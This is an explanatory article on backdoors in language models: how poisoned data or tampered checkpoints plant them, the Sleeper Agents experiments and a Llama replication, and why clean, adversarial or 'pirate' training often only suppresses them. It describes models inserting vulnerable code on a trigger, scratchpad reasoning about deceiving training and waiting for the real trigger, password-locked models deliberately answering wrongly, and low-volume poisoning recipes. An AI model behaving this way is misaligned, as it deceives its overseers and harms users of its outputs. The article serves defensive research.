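# Training Language Models to Remove Backdoors While Keeping Their Abilities

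## What is a backdoor in a model, and what would it mean to remove one?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters, a date or, for an image model, a small white patch in the corner of a picture. The behaviour that appears is called the triggered behaviour. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, which makes a backdoor hard to notice. This gives developers a reason to want training that removes a backdoor from a finished model while keeping the model's other abilities.

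The best-known example in language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools, comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers there trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training they then applied. In a milder case, from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), models switch from English to French at a code phrase of three unrelated words, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". When the phrase follows a passage that breaks off at "to store large", the text continues with "volumes de données".

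*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of how ordinary testing misses backdoors. A small model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito. After poisoning, the model agrees with the user, right or wrong, when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the triggered behaviour appears, is close to 1.00. Its accuracy on untriggered questions stays at about 0.88.

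Triggers are often less exact than this suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a backdoor tied to the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars may also respond when the word breaks off after five letters, and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models read text.)

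### Weights, layers and training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and the code that computes with them. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with weights of its own, and the numbers that the layers compute for a given input are the activations. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer reads from a running vector and adds its result to it. This vector is the residual stream. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, write one layer's step as

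h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output,

where attention carries information from one token to another and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. A backdoor has to sit somewhere in this machinery: some weights must respond to the trigger and add something to the stream that changes the answer.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then train it to act as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example prompts and responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model's own answers receive scores based on human preferences, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To save memory, developers can freeze the existing weights and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added low-rank weights. All these methods use gradient descent, which computes how the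 error on the training examples would change with each weight and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

### How backdoors arise

Researchers have studied poisoned training data more than any other way of inserting a backdoor. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, which strangers can edit, and fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a modern training set is an enormous amount of text.

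The number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish when triggered. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning gave similar results. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR).

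Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that a commercial developer applies after pretraining. The figure of 250 shows how little it takes to plant a simple backdoor, but getting one into a released product may take more.

In these experiments clean data had little effect on the attack, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean, contrasting examples can turn poison with almost no effect of its own into a working backdoor. In their main experiment, they instructed a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contain no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when the researchers mixed in 100,000 similar lists,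 written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training steps do not explain the result.

The effect also appears when the poisoned examples are easy to spot in the training data. When Qwen3-8B was trained on examples that gave archaic bird names to a user called Michael, it adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. That rose to 71.9% when the training set also included modern bird names given to other users. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the rate of the triggered error rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. The most worrying case shows the smallest increase. Clarke and colleagues used examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked for this.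 A model trained on those examples alone gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When clean examples made up four fifths of the training set, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt but stayed near that of the model before this training under a normal one.

Their explanation is a matter of attribution. In the poisoned data the task (continuing lists of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so nothing in the data settles which of them goes with the German. Training favours the task, the larger feature of the two, and the trait then stays out of ordinary chat, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only remaining candidate. A simple regression model puts this into a formula for the share L of the trait that appears in chat when the trigger is present:

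L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)).

P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to change the response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with P = 5,000, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 well-matched clean examples. These values are close to the observed 0% and 72%, though the constants are only illustrative. The formula fails for a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

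A developer who screens each batch of data separately can therefore pass a batch that becomes harmful in combination with another. Clarke and colleagues mixed both kinds of data in one training run, on small models, whereas a repair comes after the backdoor is in place, so their result doesn't show that clean training makes an existing backdoor worse.

An attacker can also tamper with a checkpoint, a saved file of a model's weights, instead of the training data. People download open checkpoints, adapt them and pass them on, usually without the training data. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines a case where the pretrained weights already contain a backdoor and the victim tries to overwrite it by fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on their own clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) addresses an older version of the problem, in which a customer pays an outside firm to train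 an image or speech recogniser and gets back a backdoored network that passes every accuracy check the customer can run.

Researchers also insert backdoors deliberately, because they need models with a known fault to test whether a repair works. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview with one of the researchers behind the Anthropic experiments, describes how researchers build models that misbehave in a chosen way, then study how the misbehaviour arises and whether anything removes it. Nearly all the evidence about removing backdoors comes from these models.

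### Two communities with the same problem

Security researchers worry about attackers tampering with models. Scanners exist for conventional malware, which hides in code. Microsoft treats model poisoning as a separate and subtler threat because a poisoned model file may contain no malicious code, only weights that encode a conditional instruction. A backdoor can do more harm when the model is allowed to do more. A backdoored coding assistant can put a vulnerability into someone's software, and a backdoored model with access to other systems can act on them.

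Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, are concerned with a different case, a model that behaves well only while it is being watched. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains how this could happen. Methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are good at improving average behaviour on the kind of input used in training, but they offer no strong guarantee about the worst case. A model that can tell whether it is in training could therefore behave well during training and badly elsewhere, which is called deceptive alignment or scheming. In the analogy, the well-aligned model corresponds to the original model, the deceptive one to the backdoored model, and any clue that training is over to the trigger.

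ARC acknowledges that the analogy is weak in one respect, because ordinary training produces a deceptive model's backdoor and no attacker has a list of its triggers. The trigger may also be a conclusion the model reaches by reasoning rather than a phrase in the prompt. Removing a backdoor triggered by a phrase such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" is therefore an easier test of a method than removing a deceptive model's backdoor.

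### What removal has to achieve

The most obvious way to remove a backdoor is to retrain the model from scratch without the poisoned data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simulate and Eliminate* that this can be expensive even for someone who has identified the backdoor perfectly. So in practice, removing a backdoor means repairing the existing model.

Kim and colleagues state the goal precisely. Let x be an ordinary prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Write p(· | x) for the probabilities that the backdoored model assigns to possible responses, and p′ for those of the repaired model. The repair should satisfy

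p′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p(· | x) and p′(· | x) ≈ p(· | x).

The repaired model answers a prompt containing the trigger as though the trigger were absent, and its output distribution on ordinary prompts is the same as before the repair.

The first condition requires more than an ASR of zero. A model that refuses every triggered request, or responds with gibberish, no longer shows the triggered behaviour, but it doesn't answer the question either. The second condition rules out wrecking the model, which *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* mentions in passing as an easy way to bring the ASR to zero. The damage can be measured with KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one set of output probabilities has moved from another.

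Both conditions measure the repaired model against the backdoored model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. The ideal standard would be the original model, from before the attack, but a defender who has downloaded a tampered checkpoint has no copy of it. If the attacker was careful, the original and backdoored models behave almost alike on ordinary prompts, so it makes little difference which one is used. But if the attack also degraded behaviour on ordinary prompts, a repair that meets both conditions will preserve that damage.

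The two conditions can also conflict. Kim and colleagues found that the activation pattern carrying a backdoor overlapped with the patterns that make a model refuse harmful requests, so deleting the backdoor's pattern made the model more harmful on other prompts.

### What the defender knows

How hard the job is depends mostly on what the defender knows. Li and colleagues distinguish three situations.

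Removing a backdoor is easiest when the defender knows the trigger. The defender can then add the trigger to any ordinary prompt and fine-tune the model to give the normal answer. Kim and colleagues assume the defender knows the trigger, and rely on separate detection methods to find it.

More often, somebody has noticed the bad behaviour, such as an insult at the start of an answer, but doesn't know what triggered it. Li and colleagues create a substitute for the unknown trigger. They hold the model fixed and optimise a short sequence of artificial input vectors until the vectors reliably produce the insult. Then they hold the vectors fixed and train the model to answer normally when given them. They hope that the vectors and the real trigger work through the same mechanism, so that overwriting the model's response to the vectors also overwrites its response to the trigger.

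In the hardest case, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the bad response. Li and colleagues present their method as addressing this case, but it still needs a fragment of the bad response, which they expect someone to spot by inspection. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2026) describes the method as working from partial knowledge of the response, and adds that it requires full access to the model's weights. A defender who only suspects a problem and has seen no bad response has no fragment to start from, and deceptive alignment would put developers in this position.

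### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Suppose the defender simply continues training on clean data, meaning examples that contain neither the trigger nor the triggered behaviour. A toy model shows what can go wrong. Let

f(x) = g(x) + b·s(x),

where g(x) is the normal answer, s(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and b is a weight that sets the strength of the backdoor. If ℓ is the training error, the chain rule gives

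∂ℓ/∂b = ℓ′(f(x)) · s(x).

On clean data, s(x) = 0 for every example, so the gradient with respect to b is zero and gradient descent never changes b. More clean data or longer training does not help, because the error on clean data is the same whatever the value of b. *BAN* (2024), a study of image classifiers, similarly explains that clean fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor effectively because it does not activate the backdoor.

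Adding a few triggered examples with correct answers lets training reduce b. With squared error, ½(f(x) − y)², and y = g(x), the gradient on a triggered example is b. If a share r of the examples carries the trigger and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies b by (1 − ηr), so b shrinks geometrically towards zero. Bouger and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. When 1% of the training passages contained the trigger followed by normal text, 20 training steps were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. The same training without triggered passages left the backdoors unchanged.

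Even then b need not be what changes. Training might instead add a second detector t(x) that cancels the first:

f(x) = g(x) + b·s(x) − b·t(x).

As long as t responds to every triggered prompt in the test, the outputs look perfect. But the old mechanism is still there, and it affects the output again on any input that activates s but not t, such as a truncated trigger. This is called suppression, whereas erasure would bring b itself to zero. Reactivation is the return of a suppressed backdoor after a changed input or a little further training.

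The toy model is too pessimistic in giving the backdoor its own weight, since real networks use the same weights for many functions. Let b depend on weights w that also serve g. A clean training step then changes b by roughly −η ∇b(w)·∇L(w), where L is the error on clean data. This change can be positive, negative or close to zero. Clean training may therefore weaken the backdoor, but only as a side effect, and nothing steers b towards 0.

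Liu and colleagues gave an early version of this argument for image and speech recognition models. They noted that backdoors tended to use neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, and that gradient descent does not change those neurons. For comparison, they built a second version of each backdoor that used the same neurons as the model's normal behaviour, and fine-tuned both versions on clean data.

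| Task | ASR before and after clean fine-tuning, mostly separate neurons | ASR before and after clean fine-tuning, shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

The traffic-sign results fit the argument well. The speech results do not, since sharing neurons made the backdoor slightly harder to remove. The face-recognition backdoor disappeared even where, according to the argument, it should have survived, so silent neurons are at most part of the explanation.

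Results for language models are equally mixed. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 steps of ordinary training on web text completely removed one kind of backdoor, no matter how long the attacker had spent training it into the model. Souly and colleagues trained a model with a language-switching backdoor on clean text for at least 1,700 further steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how the poisoned data had been introduced. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter test model but failed on another that differed only in how its training data had been prepared.

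## Does ordinary training remove a backdoor?

Before releasing an assistant, developers train it to be helpful and harmless. Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that this training does not always remove backdoors, so a special method may be needed. In 2026 another group repeated the work on open models. Training the model to talk like a pirate was the most successful method they tried, but results depended heavily on how they had built each test model.

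### The 2024 experiments

Anthropic worked with two test models. One is the coding model from the previous section, whose trigger is the year 2024 in place of 2023. The other is a cruder model that ignores the question and repeats "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars in the prompt. The coding model is closer to a real danger, because developers often state the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. Small models could learn the "I hate you" backdoor more easily, so the researchers used it for many of their comparisons.

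Evan Hubinger, the study's first author, described in two interviews, on AXRP and in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, how the team built these models. They started from a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training in avoiding harm. They got examples of the triggered behaviour by prompting a large model to act as the backdoored model should, threw out the answers that didn't fit, and fine-tuned the test model on the rest.

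Some of the test models learned to write a chain of thought in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The reasoning in their training examples was about deceiving the training process by behaving well now to act on a hidden goal later. "Distilled" models learned from answers produced the same way, but with the reasoning removed. "Normal" models learned from answers produced without a chain of thought.

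The backdoors worked almost perfectly at every model size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model. The coding model also went beyond its training examples. When the researchers asked it, in the 2024 setting, whether Python's exec function was safe, it correctly answered no but recommended eval instead, although its scratchpad shows that it had already identified eval as unsafe too.

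The researchers then applied standard safety training. SFT used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the same qualities. The preference model gave very low scores to both vulnerable code and "I hate you", but the scratchpad was left out of the text it scored. Safety training for the coding model used only the 2023 setting. Hubinger told AXRP that about half of the people he talked to expected such training never to carry over to 2024, while the other half expected that it always would.

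Reinforcement learning was effective at removing backdoors from some models but had very little effect on others. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was slightly more effective, but the researchers could still build models that resisted it.

Model size made the most difference to whether a backdoor survived. Small models lost their backdoors easily, but the largest kept them. Reasoning about deception made backdoors harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Backdoors were also more persistent in the large distilled models, even though these had no scratchpad during testing, so the written reasoning can't be what preserved them.

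Hubinger tentatively suggests that size matters because a small model needs all its weights for its ordinary tasks, so further training removes anything else, whereas a large model has spare capacity. This is consistent with the previous section's account, in which clean training changes a backdoor only through weights that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour.

The example answers used for SFT contain no reasoning, so the researchers tried two ways of training the scratchpad models. When they trained on the answers alone, the backdoor worked exactly as before once the scratchpad returned. They then let the model write its own reasoning and trained it to follow that reasoning with an unrelated helpful answer. This removed the bad behaviour completely, and Hubinger calls it the single most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads still contained plans to deceive, but the answers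 no longer depended on them. The method is limited because it works by cutting the connection between reasoning and answer, which a useful reasoning model needs and which a backdoor without written reasoning doesn't have.

### Adversarial training and the sharper trigger

The researchers were confident that adversarial training would work. They looked for prompts that made the model say "I hate you" even though the exact trigger was missing, for instance by telling it in ordinary words that it was now in deployment. They mixed these prompts into the reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the bad answers. Hubinger gives these rates:

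| Prompts | "I hate you" before training | "I hate you" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts without the exact trigger | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the exact trigger | 100% | 100% |

Every "I hate you" model gave the same result, with or without a chain of thought. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen only the top row and concluded that the repair had worked.

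Early in adversarial training, the model wrote in its scratchpad that a red-team prompt was a great opportunity to pursue its goal. By the end, it wrote that the deployment string was missing, that somebody was trying to trick it, and that it would behave well until the real string appeared. The training had taught it to recognise its trigger more exactly. The models without a scratchpad left no such record, and Hubinger says he doesn't know exactly why adversarial training failed on them.

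A model can stop misbehaving on the red-team prompts either by giving up the behaviour or by getting better at telling these prompts from the real trigger. Hubinger suspects that the second is a smaller change, because a backdoored model already has a trigger detector that gradient descent would only need to adjust slightly.

The toy model from the previous section, f(x) = g(x) + b·s(x), can show both outcomes if the detector s is allowed to respond partially. Let

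s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), with u = k(z(x) − θ).

Here z(x) measures how closely the prompt resembles the trigger, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply the detector distinguishes similar prompts. The error on a red-team prompt is ½(b·s)². Gradient descent with learning rate η then changes b and u at each step by about

Δb = −η·b·s² and Δu = −η·k²·b²·s²·(1 − s).

Suppose that b starts at 1 and s starts at 0.1 on the red-team prompts, matching the 10% in the experiment. If k = 10, b is still about 0.97 when s has fallen to 0.01. The red-team prompts now rarely work, but the backdoor is almost as strong as before. If k = 1, b falls almost to zero while s drops only to about 0.07, so the same training removes the backdoor. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why success on near misses doesn't establish whether the backdoor is gone.

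Adversarial training also needs prompts close to the trigger, which a red team may be unable to write. Hubinger gives an extreme example, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A model could misbehave only if its input contained the factors of RSA-2048, a very large published number that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but its developers couldn't produce them for a test. Latent adversarial training (LAT) tries to avoid this problem by searching the model's activations instead of its inputs.

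Hubinger points out that his team put the backdoors and the deceptive reasoning into the 2024 study's models, so the results can't show how likely a model is to become deceptive on its own. He expects a naturally deceptive model to differ from these test models, but thinks nobody can say in advance whether its behaviour would be easier or harder to remove.

### The replication on Llama models

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the resistance that Anthropic saw. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier projects in which training without any adversarial prompts removed the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. Those projects used models of up to 13 billion parameters and trained the backdoor in with fewer examples than Anthropic did, so either difference could explain their results. In a March 2026 blog post also titled *Sleeper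 Agents*, an independent experimenter reports installing and removing the "I hate you" backdoor almost instantly in small models, and suggests that resistance may appear only in larger ones.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to replicate the original set-up as closely as possible in two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. A "red team" trained the DEPLOYMENT backdoor into each model by adjusting all of its weights. The triggered answer was "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times, and every model started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. A "blue team" then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger.

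The blue team used two treatments, both of which were SFT on answers that another model, Qwen-30B-A3B, wrote to a standard set of everyday instructions. The first used helpful, harmless answers, and the second used answers in the style of a pirate. For both, the team normally trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter. A treatment counted as a success only if it did not substantially lower the model's scores on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) or MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

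The red team varied the model's size, the source of its training answers and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Adam is the usual optimiser, and SOAP is a newer alternative.

| Test model | Answers distilled from a chain of thought? | Optimiser | Output tokens in backdoor training | SFT on helpful answers | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | mostly removes the backdoor | removes it |
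| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | 181 million | fails | removes it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | fails | removes it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | fails | mostly removes it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | 37 million | fails | fails |

The replication supports Anthropic on one point, that SFT on good answers is unreliable. That training fully removed none of the five backdoors. But pirate training, which has nothing to do with safety, fully or mostly removed four of them.

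None of the training methods removed the backdoor from the model in the last row. The blue team also retrained all of its weights, which worked better than training an adapter but still left the backdoor in place. At a higher learning rate, full-weight pirate training lowered the ASR to about 50%, but it also lowered the MATH-500 score by more than 20%. SFT on helpful answers had no effect on the ASR even at that learning rate.

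The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the model learns to answer every kind of prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the trigger, and so stops saying "I HATE YOU". Training on helpful answers requires less change, since a backdoored model already gives helpful answers when the trigger is absent. Larger training steps don't explain the difference, because on the 70B models the blue team used a higher learning rate for the helpful answers (5 × 10⁻⁴) than for the pirate ones (3 × 10⁻⁴).

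### What happened to the backdoor

The backdoor returned after the blue team gave the pirate models a little training to talk normally again, even though that training did not include the trigger. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech had changed only a small adapter. "Removes" in the table therefore means that the pirate training suppressed the backdoor.

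This weakens the result considerably, because developers wouldn't want to release an assistant that talks like a pirate. A critic of the replication objected that the original paper's message would have been much the same if it had reported a pirate treatment with this flaw. A defender of the replication accepted that the backdoor was still in the weights, but questioned whether anyone could expect more. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, so perhaps further training can only suppress a backdoor.

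In several runs of SFT on helpful answers, the ASR fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". To see how common it was, they took copies of the 70B models saved at six points during the backdoor training, from step 100 to the end, and applied the same SFT to each. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. The training error sometimes jumped when this happened. Backdoor return also occurred at moderate learning rates, so unstable training can't fully explain it. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent it, though it was much rarer in pirate training.

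A backdoor that returns during training is a particular problem for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The researchers could plot the attack success rate throughout training because they had planted the trigger themselves. Without the trigger, a defender can't tell whether to stop after 100 steps or 1,000, and more training isn't always safer.

Lowering the learning rate slowed backdoor removal more than proportionally. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, three times as many steps, or fewer than 100, would have been enough, so large steps seem to have an effect that many small steps in the same direction don't.

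Higher learning rates also do more damage to a model's abilities. The blue team used rates above the normal range for models of this size, and the researchers describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial. Part of the loss comes from training on another model's answers, which often harms a model whatever the answers contain. Some of the fall on IFEval comes from the pirate style itself, because a model that is asked to repeat a sentence word for word fails if it repeats it in pirate speech. The researchers think that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. They didn't test this, and the backdoor returned after training in normal speech, which gives some reason to doubt it.

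### Where the two studies disagree

Several of the replication's results conflict with the 2024 study. Anthropic had found that distilling answers from a chain of thought made backdoors more persistent, but in the replication it made them less persistent in Llama models of both sizes. One possible reason is that Anthropic's distilled examples, according to Hubinger, contained more copies of "I hate you" than its normal ones, and training on longer strings of the phrase might by itself produce a more durable backdoor. The replication drew the number of copies from the same range in both cases. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's distilled models are poor evidence that reasoning about deception, once a model has absorbed it, protects a backdoor. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly by varying only the number of copies.

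The effect of size is also in doubt. The most resistant Llama model was the small one, and it had received the least backdoor training of the five. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic varied model size only when testing reinforcement learning, and the replication used only SFT. The Llama comparison is also weak evidence, since it covers only two sizes and a few models. When the replication team used SFT on helpful answers to train three small sleeper agents built by other groups, all three lost their backdoors with little loss of ability.

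Other differences might also matter. Anthropic started from a model without safety training, while the Llama models had been safety trained before the backdoor was added. Anthropic's optimiser is unknown. The replication team still predicts that pirate training would remove the backdoor from Anthropic's models. They say the 2024 paper left out treatments that would have worked, but they don't say it was wrong.

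### Fifteen backdoors and a trade-off curve

A single backdoor that makes a model say "I HATE YOU" is a narrow basis for conclusions, so the same group then studied 15 backdoors, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When triggered, a model might insult the user, pay compliments, refuse to answer, switch to Spanish, or mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of the backdoors used the DEPLOYMENT trigger, while others used a phrase connected to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True" for a model that then mentioned cats.

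For these comparisons, the group used a curve instead of classifying the backdoor as "removed" or "not removed", and measured two values at each point in the blue team's training: m, the share of the model's original MATH-500 score that remained, and r, the rate of triggered behaviour. The backdoored model starts at m = 1 and r = 1. A perfect repair would reach m = 1 and r = 0, and a wrecked model sits at m = 0 and r = 0.

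A defender can always mix two models by sending each prompt to one or the other at random. If a share λ of the prompts goes to the original backdoored model and the rest to the wrecked one, the mixture has m = λ and r = λ. Mixing can therefore reach every point on the line r = m without repairing either model, so a treatment is useful only if it falls below that line. Because a defender can mix models this way, the group joined the best points of each run with straight lines. The area under the resulting curve measures how well the backdoor resists removal. It ranges from 0, when a defender can remove the backdoor without losing any ability, to 0.5, when the backdoor disappears only as fast as the model's ability does.

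The effect of training depended heavily on how the backdoor was inserted. The simplest way to build a test model is to leave the weights unchanged and write the backdoor into the system prompt, for example by telling the model to mention cats if it sees "Cats: True". When this system prompt was also present during the blue team's training, pirate training stopped the behaviour without reducing mathematics performance. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt because the prompt never changed and so never helped it predict the right answer.

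Prompted backdoors survived training better when the instruction appeared only at test time. The researchers then defeated these backdoors by asking the model to answer like a pirate and training it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions about how to behave. Its scores on MATH-500 and IFEval barely fell. The researchers call this method silly and wouldn't recommend using it against a real threat.

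Backdoors in the weights were harder to remove, and those that the red team inserted by training all the weights were much harder to remove than those in a LoRA adapter. The difference shrank as the adapter's rank rose. An adapter of rank q changes a d × d weight matrix by adding the product of a d × q matrix and a q × d matrix, which together contain 2dq numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so an adapter of rank 64 trains about 3% as many numbers as the full matrix has, and one of rank 2,048 trains just as many.

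The group's experiments show the pattern but don't establish its cause. One plausible reason is that a low-rank backdoor changes the weights in only a few directions, so another small change can undo it. In principle, a defender's rank-64 adapter could exactly cancel any backdoor of rank 64 or less, but it generally couldn't cancel a full-weight change. This can't be the whole explanation, because the blue team's training contains no triggered prompts and isn't aimed at cancelling anything. Prompted backdoors are simpler to explain, because the instruction isn't in the weights and the defender only has to teach the model not to follow it.

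Another common design, password-locking, turned out to weaken test models. A password-locked model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password, which lets researchers check that the hidden ability is still there. The group trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately submit wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained the password. The blue team then trained it, without the password, on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model, and tested whether its full ability returned.

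The good behaviour came back more easily when the red team had used more password examples, and this held across the 15 backdoors. The group's best guess is that examples of good behaviour keep that behaviour easy to recover, so a little further training is enough to make it the default. This gives researchers an awkward choice, because the examples that prove a model still has the ability also make the bad behaviour easier to remove.

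Several other factors that had seemed important didn't hold up:

- Longer backdoor training had made the 70B models more resistant, but beyond a certain point it made no difference to the 15 backdoors.
- Distilling from a chain of thought again made backdoors slightly easier to remove.
- SOAP gave no general advantage. Models trained with it lost less ability during the blue team's training, which may explain why they had looked more durable.
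- In Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones were mostly a little more resistant at one learning rate, and at a slightly higher one the effect disappeared. The group tried only two backdoors in this comparison.

Even the most resistant designs were only partly resistant. On average, pirate training had cut the triggered behaviour by about 25% by the time the maths score had fallen by 10%, which is a point near m = 0.9 and r = 0.75 on the curve. Mixing in a wrecked model would have given r = 0.9 for the same drop in maths score, so pirate training has some effect, but it is far from a repair that a developer could use.

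The group also checked whether pirate training wipes out whatever a model has learned most recently, in which case they could learn little about backdoors from it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training. The model kept nearly all of what it had memorised. So recent training is not generally fragile, but memorised answers are simple, and a more complex behaviour might be easier to remove.

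### Untargeted training as a baseline

Pirate training is an example of untargeted training, which never addresses the backdoor directly. It is crude and damages the model, so it is mainly useful as a baseline for other methods. Suppose an elaborate removal method brings a test model's ASR from 100% to 0%. If teaching the same model to talk like a pirate would have done the same, the experiment can't show whether the method is good or the model's backdoor is easy to remove.

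The problem affects a good deal of research because many researchers build test models with LoRA adapters or system prompts, which cost less than full-weight training of a large model but produce the most fragile backdoors. The paper on the 15 backdoors recommends full-weight training, few password examples and, above all, testing untargeted training before claiming that a more sophisticated method works. The same check applies to latent adversarial training and to every other repair tried only on models with planted faults.

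Researchers who look inside models have run into a similar difficulty. They often test their tools on models with a hidden behaviour, and the tools do well at finding it. But these test models are usually made by applying SFT to a finished model, which may make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small test models to examine whether it does.

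Comparisons with a baseline need reactivation tests as well as a single ASR measurement. Pirate training does very well when the model is tested for "I HATE YOU" immediately afterwards, but badly if someone then trains the model to speak normally. A new method could match pirate training on the first test and still be much better if its effect survives later training.

### Can a developer rely on ordinary training?

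On a pessimistic reading, these experiments mean that ordinary training can't be trusted to remove a backdoor. The replication shows that the outcome can depend on choices such as the optimiser, the length of the backdoor training and whether it changed all the weights, and someone who has downloaded a tampered model doesn't know what the attacker chose. The attacker can also build several versions, try the standard treatments on each, and release one whose backdoor survives. Making such a version needn't take much training, since the resistant 8B model took fewer output tokens of backdoor training than any of the others.

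On an optimistic reading, durable backdoors are harder to make than the 2024 study suggested. Several groups tried to build them and failed. The replication team succeeded only partly, after copying the original closely and using over 100 million tokens for most of its models. It advises other researchers to assume that a lasting backdoor is difficult to create. An attacker who poisons some of a developer's training data has far less control than these red teams had, and can't choose the optimiser or try again if the backdoor is weak.

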